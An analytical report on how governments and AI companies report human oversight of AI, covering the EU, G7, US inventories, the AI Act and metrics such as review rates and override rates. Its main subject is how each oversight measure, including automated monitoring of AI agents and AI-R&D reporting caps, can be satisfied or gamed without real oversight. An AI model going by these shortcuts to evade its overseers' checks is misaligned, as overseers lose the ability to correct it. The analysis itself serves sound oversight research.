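The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists what the statement must contain: the restriction, the facts behind it, the legal or contractual ground, the user's options for redress, and whether the platform used automated means. The platform also sends the statement, without personal data, to a public European Commission database, so researchers do not have to search hundreds of websites. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls this revolutionary compared with ordinary transparency reports, because outsiders can analyse individual decisions instead of the company's totals.

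A platform has less room than a New York employer to decide that the duty does not apply to it, but it still fills in every entry itself, including the one on automation. If software flags a post and a moderator presses "remove" after two seconds, the platform can truthfully state that it used automated means. The same statement would be true if the moderator had read the whole conversation first. The entry therefore does not show how carefully a person checked the software's decision, just as a referee's signature does not show how carefully the referee read a paper.

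Researchers can partly check the database entries because platforms describe the same work elsewhere. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) explains that large platforms must also publish a transparency report every six months, which includes the error rate of their automated moderation. Suppose a report attributes 600,000 removals to software, while the platform's database entries for the same months mark 900,000 as automated. The report may count only removals in which no person took part, while the database counts every removal that began with a software flag. Staff may have set the field to "automated" by default and never changed it. Or someone may have chosen the lower figure for the report because more people read the report than the database. A supervisor could use the mismatch to question the platform, but could not tell from it alone which explanation is right.

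*From Reports to Reality* (2025) tested Instagram's compliance data for consistency. According to *Record Sufficiency*, empirical studies have found large differences between platforms in what they submit to the database. Those differences are weak evidence of misconduct, since platforms host different content, apply different rules and may interpret the form differently.

Comparing a platform's database entries with its transparency reports is also a weaker check than an audit test, because the platform writes both, whereas the federal test that American schools take comes from outside the school. If the entries and the report draw on the same faulty log, they will agree. The comparison is most useful for finding decisions that the platform never submitted, since these are missing from the database but may be counted in the report's totals.

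### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, and it produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD has invited organisations to report how they follow it. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the topics they are asked about include risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. Reporting is voluntary and now open to organisations that deploy AI as well as those that develop it.

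Few organisations have submitted reports. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 19 companies in the first publication of April 2025. The OECD's analysis that year covered 20 organisations, and the OECD now gives 25 reports for the first round. Late submissions may explain the difference. Because reporting is voluntary, a company that doesn't report has not broken a rule, and its absence is not evidence about its safeguards.

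Reporters describe their practices, methods and governance in narrative form, as UDLAP, a Mexican university, notes on its global observatory's site. This format offers little to game, since there is no rate to raise or threshold to cross, but it leaves a good deal of room for symbolic compliance. For example, a company could truthfully write that a committee of senior staff reviews every serious risk, even if the committee has never delayed a product. The OECD found that the organisations' approaches to identifying and evaluating risk were as diverse as the risks that concerned them. That diversity may reflect real differences between, say, a chatbot company and a telecoms firm, or questions loose enough to allow almost any answer.

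The organisations have their own reasons for taking part, and those that gave feedback described internal benefits. Writing the answers may well show a company that two of its departments assess the same risk differently, which would be useful even if no outsider read the answers. The OECD publishes the reports in full under the reporter's name, but CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* records the OECD's caution that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification.

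The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* drew preliminary insights from the reports of the first 20 organisations, and the next review will use reports received by 1 September 2026. Companies can learn from such a review what others claim to do. The OECD would need evidence beyond a company's own account to find out whether the company's committee ever delayed a product.

### The US federal inventories

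Since 2020, an executive order has required American federal agencies to list their uses of AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses in the 2025 round, five times as many as in 2023. Brookings fellow Valerie Wirtschafter told the government technology news site FedScoop that the increase probably reflects both greater use and better reporting, along with a sudden jump in the number of uses listed by NASA.

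Agency AI inventories omit some uses because the rules permit it. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from certifying their ordinary commercial AI products, and lets other agencies certify that they use such products without listing each one. According to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, the Justice Department states that its inventory is incomplete because the law restricts what it may share. These omissions are not evidence of an agency's good or bad faith, but they limit what the public can learn about policing and security.

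Federal agencies must list every "high-impact" use and describe its safeguards, such as testing before deployment, monitoring and a way for people to appeal. Government Executive counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 round, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Brookings found that some required information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed. If the field for the appeal process is blank, the agency may have no such process, or an official may not have filled in the form. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent website that compiles the entries, therefore marks blanks as "not stated".

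The definition also changed between rounds. In 2024 agencies had to flag a use if its output would "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes, and in 2025 only if it was "the principal basis" for them. Among the uses that Brookings could match between the two years, 175 kept the flag and 32 lost it, including nine used by the Justice Department for law enforcement. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency explained that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. The new wording supports that explanation, so a downgrade may be a correct reading of a narrower rule, though that reading may also be convenient for the agency. Brookings could not follow many other uses because some agencies give them no permanent number. Permanent numbers would make it possible to track the same tools from year to year, much as a fixed list of pupils keeps school ratings based on the same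 pupils.

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place for high-impact uses of AI or stop using the tools. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their updated inventories.

| Agency | Situation after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage |
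| Labor | Reported one high-impact use and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards; its inventory showed monitoring unfinished and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one use; gave no information on an appeal process for its other two |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
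| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Commerce, Health, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no update and did not answer |

The deadline led Veterans Affairs to take four tools out of use or move them back to an earlier stage. The 90 completed entries are harder to judge, because staff may have built the safeguards, written down those they already had, or described safeguards that hardly operate. It is also unclear whether relabelling tools reflected any change in practice. Energy's two relabelled tools were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant. It is quite possible that the earlier label was the mistake, but the department did not explain. Settling this would require comparing what its staff did with Copilot before and after the change.

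Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings rejected this as an excuse because agencies had known the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, added that agencies had been preparing similar safeguards since March 2024. The silent departments therefore probably knew of the duty, but it is unclear whether they lacked the safeguards or only failed to publish them.

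### When a claim of oversight removes the duty to report

New York's law and the federal rule both apply only if the tool has enough influence on the decision, and the organisation that uses the tool judges how much influence it has. In its award entry, DETR says that its referees keep full authority over every ruling. Under either test, an agency in that position could argue that the tool is only one input among several and that the agency therefore owes no report. If referees sign nearly every draft unread, that argument is false, but the agency no longer has to provide the evidence that would refute it.

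Many agencies probably make this argument honestly. Their managers see the procedure they designed, in which a person decides, and may have no figures on how often that person disagrees with the tool. A legislature could avoid the problem by basing the duty to report on facts that are easier to check, such as whether a decision-maker sees a score, recommendation or draft from the tool before ruling on someone's benefits. More agencies would then have to report, including some whose staff really do decide for themselves, but finding out which ones those are would require the extra paperwork.

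### Readers of the reports, and the missing peers

None of the four systems has true peer review. New York's employers hire auditors, who test a tool for bias but do not compare how different employers supervise it. In the EU, the Commission collects the entries and encourages researchers to analyse them. OMB publishes a combined list of federal uses, and think tanks and journalists have done much of the public comparing. The Hiroshima framework comes closest in its aims, since OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* names peer learning as one of them. But under its procedure, companies submit reports, which are published and then analysed by the OECD. Companies have no opportunity to question each other, whereas a government in Brussels had five minutes to question another's pension strategy.

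Outsiders have therefore done part of the work that peers would do, though they know less and have no right to ask for files. The New York department took its 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, the employer of Gerchick and one of her co-authors. So the city's main review of employers' audits seems to have relied partly on a search that students did for extra credit.

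## Measures of human oversight and how each can be satisfied without it

New York's hiring law and the federal inventory rule let an organisation avoid reporting if a person, rather than the tool, makes the decision. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Organisations in the EU will therefore have to show that this oversight actually happens, and most of the evidence will come from their own files.

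### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The Act divides the duty between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If the Act applied to Nevada's appeals tool, Google would be the provider and DETR the deployer.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

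- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, the deployer also may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

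*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not just be present. On that reading, a referee who is allowed to change a draft but never has time to read it does not satisfy the article.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery is 2 August 2028. Few organisations have yet had to prove that their oversight works, so much of the compliance literature consists of arguments about what could go wrong.

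### Why compliance is hard to test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check. An auditor can use a checklist that asks, for example, whether the overseer has received adequate training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Or researchers can watch overseers at work for a set period and record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and correct the outputs accurately.

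The checklist takes little effort, but it can show that an organisation complies without showing that its oversight is effective. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes checking, among other things, that an operator can take control at any time and that the organisation has defined and documented its oversight. A working override button and a written policy would pass both checks, even if nobody reads the system's output.

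Watching overseers at work measures the right thing, but it requires people who can design and interpret such studies. The results from one workplace may not apply to another, and it is unclear whether a new version of the system or a change of staff calls for a new study. Langer and colleagues suggest using the checklist first, then an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result. But an office that complies only symbolically, with a complete set of certificates and inattentive staff, would clearly pass the checklist and never be tested, so a supervisor would also have to test some of the offices that pass.

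Technical standards might settle some of this, but in 2025 they were still in preparation. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always explain afterwards why it was the best one available.

The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is especially hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. They argue that the law should require measures that make the bias less likely. But Article 14 places the duty on the provider, while the deployer controls several of the bias's causes, including workload and the working environment. They think courts could read a matching duty for deployers into Article 26, which doesn't mention the bias.

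A court would also struggle to find out whether the bias had occurred. One wrong decision proves little, since a careful person can make the same mistake. Re-running the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of the work, for example by checking time stamps for signs of inattention.

Sometimes nobody can say which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a hiring system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's minimum of 80%. An overseer who lets the result stand has ignored that minimum, but may be right under EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. Legal rulings are also hard to check, because the only test of a ruling is another legal procedure. DETR could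 uncontroversially identify a draft that cites a repealed statute, but not always one that weighs a witness's testimony badly.

### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan's Ford School, sees a more basic problem than testing. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that they assume, without examining it, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggested to him that people can't. The policies then do harm by legitimising faulty systems and giving a false sense of security.

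Nevada's contract, for example, allows one decision in ten to be wrong. A legislator who would reject a tool with that error rate may accept it if told that a referee reads every draft. If the referees miss most of the errors, the promise of oversight has helped introduce a system that the legislator would otherwise have stopped. Green instead proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify the algorithm in advance and present evidence that the planned human checks work.

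One reply is that oversight works under certain conditions. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) hold that it is effective if and only if four conditions are met. As Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) summarise them in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, an overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions (which an exhausted person may lack) and the motivation to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues find the first two in the AI Act's provisions on override, competence and authority, but motivation is harder to secure by law.

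*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. It distinguishes three levels. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails. At the second, the person detects wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. At the highest, the person also leaves good outputs alone, and the person and system together do better than either would alone.

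These replies concede much to Green. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. The remaining disagreement is over how often real workplaces can meet the conditions, and listing the conditions does not resolve it. But if the conditions matter as much as Sterz and colleagues believe, Green's general doubt about human ability is too broad, and whether human oversight works will differ from one office to the next. Both views imply that an agency should have evidence about its own reviewers before it relies on them.

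### Seven measures

The table lists seven measures that an agency could report. The third column gives the seemingly easiest way to improve each figure without improving oversight.

| Measure | What it records | Cheapest way to improve it | Closest documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named overseer | Someone holds the role | Add the title to an existing job | An OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code |
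| Training completed | Staff finished a course | Shorten the course and drop the test | Argued, not documented |
| Share of outputs reviewed | Someone opened or approved the output | Count a click as a review | AI software projects where coverage held steady while comments per line fell |
| Time per review | Time between opening and approving | Leave the file open | A workshop that allowed under 15 seconds per item |
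| Override rate | Outputs rejected or changed | Reword harmless sentences, or reject at random | Argued, not documented |
| Written reasons | Text in the reasons field | Use a template, or let the AI write it | Argued, not documented |
| Defects found later | Errors that came to light | Look for fewer errors | A New York City review that found one problem where state auditors found at least 17 |

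None of these cases shows an organisation deliberately inflating an oversight figure, which may be because few have had to report such figures with anything at stake. The third column is still mostly a prediction, although schools and employment services found comparable shortcuts once their reported figures had consequences.

### Overseers, training and important decisions

The first two measures are the easiest to satisfy. DETR could name an oversight officer in an afternoon, and a 20-minute online module could raise the share of trained referees from zero to 100% in a week.

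A supervisor can use these measures to find clear failures, but should give an agency little credit for passing them. If nobody at an agency has the authority to change an output, for example, the agency has no human oversight in the sense of Article 14, however good its other figures are.

A person can be responsible for a system's work without looking at it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that people in his field are becoming less able and less willing to take "true ownership" of work that AI models drive, and that he barely looks at raw code himself. This is one person's account of a laboratory, and benefits offices may differ, but a list of responsible staff would not have shown what he describes.

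Asking what people did in particular decisions may be more informative. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes a survey for companies that use AI in their own research and development. Whenever staff make a high-stakes decision, such as launching a large training run, they would record how AI took part, for instance whether it produced the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that they adopted without significant change. They would also rate how crucial its part was and describe how they oversaw it.

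A company could add these questions to the form people already sign to approve such decisions. The answers would still be self-reports, and Chan and colleagues note that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. The survey also does not show whether the decision was good. Its advantage over a job title is that a false answer concerns a particular event, which colleagues may remember and documents may contradict.

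### Share of outputs reviewed

An agency that counts each approval as a review can report that staff reviewed every output, even if they approved outputs without checking them. Some governments reported figures of 100% for individual action plans in the European Employment Strategy, and these may have meant just as little.

Software development offers better evidence on this measure because many projects publicly record who reviewed what. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a contributor proposes a change, and others can comment on particular lines before it becomes part of the project. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations with prominent AI projects. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces in these projects, with the nine months to June 2026.

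They separated changes with visible signs of AI authorship, such as a coding tool's signature, from those without. They put 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter into a third group, called fleet operators. A change counted as reviewed if at least one person other than its author had formally reviewed it. As a rough measure of attention, they counted reviewers' line-by-line comments per thousand lines of code in the reviewed changes.

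| | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, no visible AI | 77–78% | 79% |
| Reviewed, visible AI | none detected | 71% |
| Reviewed, fleet operators | 44–55% | 20% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, no visible AI | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, visible AI | none detected | 1.44 |

For changes without visible AI, the share reviewed stayed close to 80%, while comments per thousand lines fell by 54%. A supervisor who received only the share reviewed would have seen little change. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, so reviewers had far more to read.

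The fall in comments is smaller than it looks, partly because individual changes grew longer. The study's monthly figures imply that the average reviewed change without visible AI grew from about 370 lines to about 600. Comments per change fell by roughly a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1. If the added lines were repetitive, reviewers may have had less to say about each one. The line counts also include automatically generated files, up to 20,000 lines per change.

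Bodkin and colleagues report several other reasons for caution:

- The set of active repositories changed over time. In the 332 that were active in every quarter studied, comments fell from 4.04 to 2.11 per thousand lines, which is slightly less than half, and fleet operators' review rate in June 2026 was 44% instead of 20%.
- The difference in review rates between changes with and without visible AI disappears when repositories count according to their number of core contributors instead of their volume of changes.
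- Many AI tools leave no trace, so some of the code without visible AI is probably AI-written. The 17% of changes with such traces in the last quarter is a minimum.
- Fleet operators are defined by volume alone, and the study did not establish how they use AI.
- Open-source projects differ from the private work of AI companies, and contributors may have reasons to hide their use of AI.

The study describes the decline as "suggestive of reduced attention", which seems about right. It counts comments rather than missed errors, and a reviewer can read every line carefully without commenting. Automated reviewers may also have caught faults that people used to mention. The study doesn't show gaming either, since the projects weren't reporting a review rate to a regulator. It does show that review coverage can stay level while the review itself changes a good deal.

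### Time per review

Software can record the time between a referee opening a draft and approving it. The easiest way to lengthen that time without reading more is to open the file before lunch and approve it afterward. An agency could also disable the approval button for the first five minutes, which would guarantee an average of at least five minutes but frustrate referees who read quickly.

Very short times are more informative. A referee who approves a draft ten seconds after opening a long hearing record cannot have read the record in that sitting. The referee may have read it earlier, perhaps at the hearing itself, so a supervisor should still check.

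Short review times may also result from the agency's staffing rather than carelessness. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green points out that the human overseers of Google's Gmail spam protection have a tight schedule and many cases to review. A minimum time per case would not help such reviewers unless their employer also gave them fewer cases.

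Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded students' tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or just under 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as focusing on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer that the system handled badly.

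These workshops were small, and their findings concern how participants experienced the task, not how many errors they caught. They still give a reason to doubt that reviewers should spend equal time on every output. A referee who spends 40 minutes on one difficult appeal and two minutes on each of ten simple ones averages under six minutes per appeal, and may look worse than a colleague who spends eight minutes on each.

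Chan and colleagues suggest using software that classifies what is on researchers' screens to record how they divide their working time among tasks such as reviewing AI outputs, writing code and designing experiments. This would show whether review takes up less of the day as AI produces more. It would be harder to manipulate than the time recorded on a single file, but it would raise privacy concerns. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the software would miss thinking done away from the computer and the mental effort of a review, and that a change in company priorities could shift people's time for unrelated reasons.

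### Override rate

A careful and a careless referee can have the same override rate, as the Nevada example showed, because the rate combines two quantities that a supervisor needs to know separately. The detection rate is the share of wrong AI outputs a reviewer catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs the reviewer rejects.

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. One reviewer rejects 30 of the wrong ones, a detection rate of 60%, and 19 of the 950 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 2%. These 49 overrides give an override rate of 4.9%. A second reviewer reaches the same rate by rejecting 49 recommendations at random without reading any. The provider then improves the tool so that only 10 in 1,000 recommendations are wrong, while the first reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

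| | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer, 50 errors | 30 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 4.9% |
| Random rejection, 50 errors | about 2.5 of 50 | about 46.5 of 950 | 4.9% |
| First reviewer, 10 errors | 6 of 10 | about 20 of 990 | about 2.6% |

The general relation is

override rate = (share of outputs that are wrong × detection rate) + (share that are correct × false-alarm rate)

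An override rate depends on how many outputs are wrong, how many of those errors reviewers catch, and how many correct outputs they override, so the rate alone cannot determine all three. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, an override rate of 4.9% means 49 overrides, which could include 49 of the errors, none of them, or any number in between.

In the last row of the table, the first reviewer is as vigilant as before, but her override rate has fallen by almost half, which makes it especially hard to track oversight over time. If the supervisor required an override rate of at least 4.9%, this reviewer would have to reject about 23 additional correct recommendations to reach it. The random reviewer would meet the requirement without effort and catch half an error on average.

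Wrong rejections also do harm. In a benefits office, a wrong rejection could deny money to a claimant whom the draft had correctly found eligible. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the AI Act names automation bias but not the opposite tendency, so providers may have an incentive to design systems that encourage overseers to correct too much. This would harm the deployer and the people whose cases it decides.

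OpenAI and Anthropic already report how often people intervene in the work of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with some independence. Bodkin and colleagues consider this the nearest thing to a published measure of understanding, but it does not distinguish between someone who read the code and saw a flaw and someone who noticed that the program had crashed and told the agent to try again.

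The override rate is still worth recording. A rate of zero over thousands of cases is a warning sign if the tool is known to make errors, and a sudden change is a reason to ask questions. But to estimate the detection rate, a supervisor needs cases where the right answer is known, either from a second, independent review of a sample or from planted errors.

### Written reasons

Unlike the counts, a written reason can show what a reviewer noticed. If a reviewer writes that the draft overlooked a doctor's letter on page 14, anyone can check the file. But a reviewer can also write "Reviewed and found appropriate", which fits every case and contains no specific claim to check.

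The second sort of reason is easier to produce, and AI has made the first sort easy as well. A referee could ask the tool that wrote a draft to explain why the draft is sound, then paste the answer into the form. The reason might be specific and even correct, but it would not show that the referee had checked anything. Chan and colleagues propose a survey on whether AI drafted the documents behind a decision. Supervisors could ask reviewers the same question about their written reasons.

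A rule that makes referees explain only their rejections discourages the overrides it was meant to document, because accepting a draft is less work. New York's second look at exam papers was similarly one-sided, since it covered only papers just below the pass mark. An agency could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, whatever the referee decided. Accepting a draft would then no longer save work, and the amount of writing would stay manageable.

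### Defects found later

The last measure comes closest to what oversight is for, because it counts errors the reviewer missed. Chan and colleagues describe a full version for AI companies, which they call oversight effectiveness retrospectives. The company randomly samples AI-generated work, such as code changes or analyses of experiments. For each item, it records whether and how closely a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects were found, when they were found and how serious they were. It then reports the share of defective items and the time until discovery for each level of review.

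Chan and colleagues expect this measure of oversight to take more effort than their others. Companies would have to track which parts of a product came from AI, and people can disagree about what counts as a defect, especially in a scientific paper. One company might count a quick glance as a review while another requires a detailed audit, which would make their figures hard to compare.

The number of defects found also depends on how thoroughly reviewers search. New York City's review of hiring audits found fewer problems than the State Comptroller's staff found in the same audits because the city searched less thoroughly. If DETR counted only rulings overturned on appeal as defects, it would miss every claimant who received a wrong ruling and gave up. It could then lower its defect count by making appeals harder.

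Comparing error rates between levels of review can mislead even an honest agency. Suppose DETR gives 200 difficult appeals a close review and 800 simple ones a quick look. Later checks find errors in 20 of the difficult rulings, or 10%, and in 16 of the simple ones, or 2%. Close review appears to produce five times the error rate, but a quick look would probably have led to even more errors in the difficult cases. To measure the effect of close review, DETR would have to compare cases of similar difficulty, preferably after choosing at random which ones to review closely.

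## Measures of AI dependence

Even an agency that measures its oversight well may not know whether its staff could manage without its AI tool. Most published figures on AI describe use, the share of the work that AI does. An organisation can report use for years without finding out how dependent it is, meaning how much it would lose if the tool were withdrawn.

### Two teams with the same share of AI work

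Suppose DETR has one team of referees in Reno and another in Las Vegas, and the tool drafts 80% of each team's rulings (an invented figure). One week, the agency switches the tool off.

| | Reno | Las Vegas |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings drafted by AI in an ordinary week | 80% | 80% |
| Correct rulings in an ordinary week | 47 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Correct rulings with the tool off | 34 of 36 | 17 of 25 |
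| Fall in correct rulings | 28% | 64% |

Both teams slow down, but Reno's rulings are as accurate as before, so a few more referees could make up for the lost speed. Las Vegas gets about one ruling in three wrong, so overtime there would also produce more wrong rulings. An agency that reports dependence should therefore report speed and accuracy separately.

A large fall does not prove that anyone has lost a skill. Let B be a team's performance before the tool arrived, W its performance with the tool now, and U its unaided performance now. Then

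W − U = (W − B) + (B − U)

The left side of the equation is dependence. On the right, W − B is the improvement since the tool arrived, and B − U is the decline in unaided work, which is called deskilling if the cause is lost skill. Suppose both teams used to produce 34 correct rulings a week. Reno's dependence is then 13 + 0, so it depends on the tool only because the tool is useful, while Las Vegas's is 13 + 17.

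### What Anthropic's 26% counts

The most discussed figure on AI use comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Claude "led" 26% of that research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

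"Leads" is level AL4 on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale as running from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

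More than 90% of the work, including the 26%, was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5. Anthropic could therefore have reported the share of work done by AI as over 90%, 26% or zero, depending on which level it used as the threshold. The headline of Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* replaced "leads" with "drives", a looser term that the scale does not define.

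The border between the two middle levels is also a matter of judgement. Suppose a researcher asks Claude why a training run keeps failing, rejects two explanations and accepts a third. One rater might call that close direction, and another supervision with corrections. Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Written records may also miss what a researcher worked out without writing it down, which would make Claude's part look larger. Anthropic could check the ratings by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks.

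METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain.

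The 26% would be the same whether or not Anthropic's staff could do that work themselves. The company's monitoring figures are a better clue to dependence. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time. According to Mint, a monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review, and about 50 cases reach a person. Without the automated review, people would have 2,000 times as many cases to look at. Anthropic would presumably stop many of the agents before letting that happen, but it would then lose their work too.

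### Shares of AI-written code

Companies also publish the share of their code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues put the share at 50% of new code at Google, citing Alphabet's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025. Anthropic reported more than 80% for May 2026. By the time Bodkin and colleagues wrote their paper, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were all reporting 75% or more.

These figures count different things, so they don't rank the companies. Anthropic's covers code merged into its production codebase, so it leaves out drafts that staff threw away. Google's covers "new code". In a 2024 account of its programming tools, Google defined the AI share as the characters that programmers accepted from AI suggestions, divided by those characters plus the ones they typed by hand. If the later figures follow the same formula, they include text that programmers deleted afterwards.

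Suppose a programmer types 400 characters and accepts 600 from an AI tool, then deletes 400 of the tool's characters and merges the remaining 600 characters of code. The AI share is 60% of the characters typed or accepted (600 of 1,000) and 33% of the characters merged (200 of 600). If her company credits AI with every change it helped to write, the share is 100%.

Press figures also vary. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's headline about the same company's code put the figure at "over 90". Anthropic cautions that counting lines of code overstates its engineers' productivity gains.

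A high share may still be a warning of dependence in later years, because somebody has to maintain the code. Programmers who could write a new program unaided may be unable to repair an old one that none of them wrote or read. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and the employee realises they have no idea what they have been doing. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher wrote that staff now have to ask a second copy of a model to read what the first produced, though people still read the code themselves a model generation or so earlier. These are remarks from two people, and nobody has measured how common the experience is.

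### The Census Bureau's change of question

The definition of AI use can greatly affect a measured rate, even when nobody gains from it. The US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses used to ask whether they had used AI in producing goods or services. In November 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, and measured use rose from about 10% to about 18%.

A bakery that uses a chatbot to write job advertisements, but not to bake or sell bread, could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one without changing anything it does. An analyst who joined the two series would report a sudden 80% rise in AI use. The new question is probably better for measuring how many firms use AI at all, and the old one for measuring how many use it in their main work. To keep the series comparable, a statistical office can put both questions to similar samples for a while and measure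 how much the wording changes the answers.

Both versions count the businesses that use AI, not how much of their work depends on it. The bakery counts as one user, and so does a law firm that could no longer draft a contract without AI.

### Reasons to report a high figure, and a low one

Companies can have reasons to either overstate or understate their use of AI, so it is hard for a supervisor to tell which way the reported figures are likely to be biased. This is easier with figures on oversight, because organisations nearly always want their oversight to look strong. A company that sells an AI system has a reason to report that its own staff rely on it heavily, because this helps advertise the product. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong results for marketing and recruitment, but also warn that they may understate automation for fear of government intervention.

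Low figures matter most when a company has to show that its systems are not yet dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the judgement so rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, one of whom had never directly answered a key question. The staff may well have been right, but a survey of 16 colleagues gives outsiders little way to tell whether they reached that conclusion carefully or because it suited the company.

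The incentives can also change after a company starts publishing. Anthropic writes that it would expect its numbers to shift if AI companies coordinated to slow development. Suppose such an agreement capped AI-led research at 30% of the total, and a company was at 35%. Its researchers could break each high-level request into several smaller ones and approve every step. This would move tasks from "leads" to "collaborates", and the company would meet the cap even though the same models were doing the same work.

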